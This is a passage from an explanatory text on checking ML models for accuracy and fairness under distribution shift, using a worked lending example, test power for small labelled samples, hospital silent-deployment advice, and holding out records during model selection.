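The wrong assumption can lead to a very bad choice. Suppose the lender assumes label shift in its new region and estimates that 2% of group B repays. The formula gives an error of about 30% for its current rule and 2% for rejecting everyone in group B, so the lender would reject the whole group. In fact, rejecting everyone has an error of 32%, compared with 26% for the current rule. The lender would also conclude from the estimate that the current rule still satisfies equalized odds, when its true positive rate for group B has fallen to 0.56.

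### The value of a few target outcomes

A small labelled sample from the target population is enough to catch a mistake of that size. Among 100 randomly chosen applicants from group B, about 32 would repay, but the lender had expected only two.

Smaller changes are harder to detect. Suppose a recession has cut group B's repayment rate at grade 2 from 0.5 to 0.3. Only about 20 of the 100 applicants would have grade 2, and a standard test at the 5% level would detect the change about 42% of the time. If the lender instead collected all 100 outcomes from applicants with grade 2, the test would detect the change about 98% of the time. Targeting the applicants whose outcomes matter most can be more useful than collecting a larger random sample, provided the lender knows which applicants those are.

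A hundred outcomes are also too few to choose reliably between similar models. The difference in error between the lender's rule and rejecting everyone in group B is 6 percentage points, with a standard error of about 5 points. With 1,000 outcomes, the standard error would be below 2 points.

Outcomes are easier to collect in some applications than in others. To check the repayment rate at grade 1, a lender would have to lend to some applicants it expects to default. Hospitals can often collect outcomes more easily. Schrouff and colleagues suggest running a model at a new site without letting it influence care. The hospital records each patient's length of stay as usual and can then compare it with the prediction. Schrouff and colleagues also recommend collecting data from likely deployment sites early, while the developers can still change the model, and monitoring fairness after deployment.

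The developer should set aside some of the labelled target records when choosing a model. Suppose 20 models all have a true fairness gap of 0.1, and each measurement has a standard error of 0.09. If the measurement errors were independent, there would be an 87% chance of measuring a gap within 0.02 of zero for at least one model. The developer would need records not used in the choice to discover that this model was no fairer than the others.
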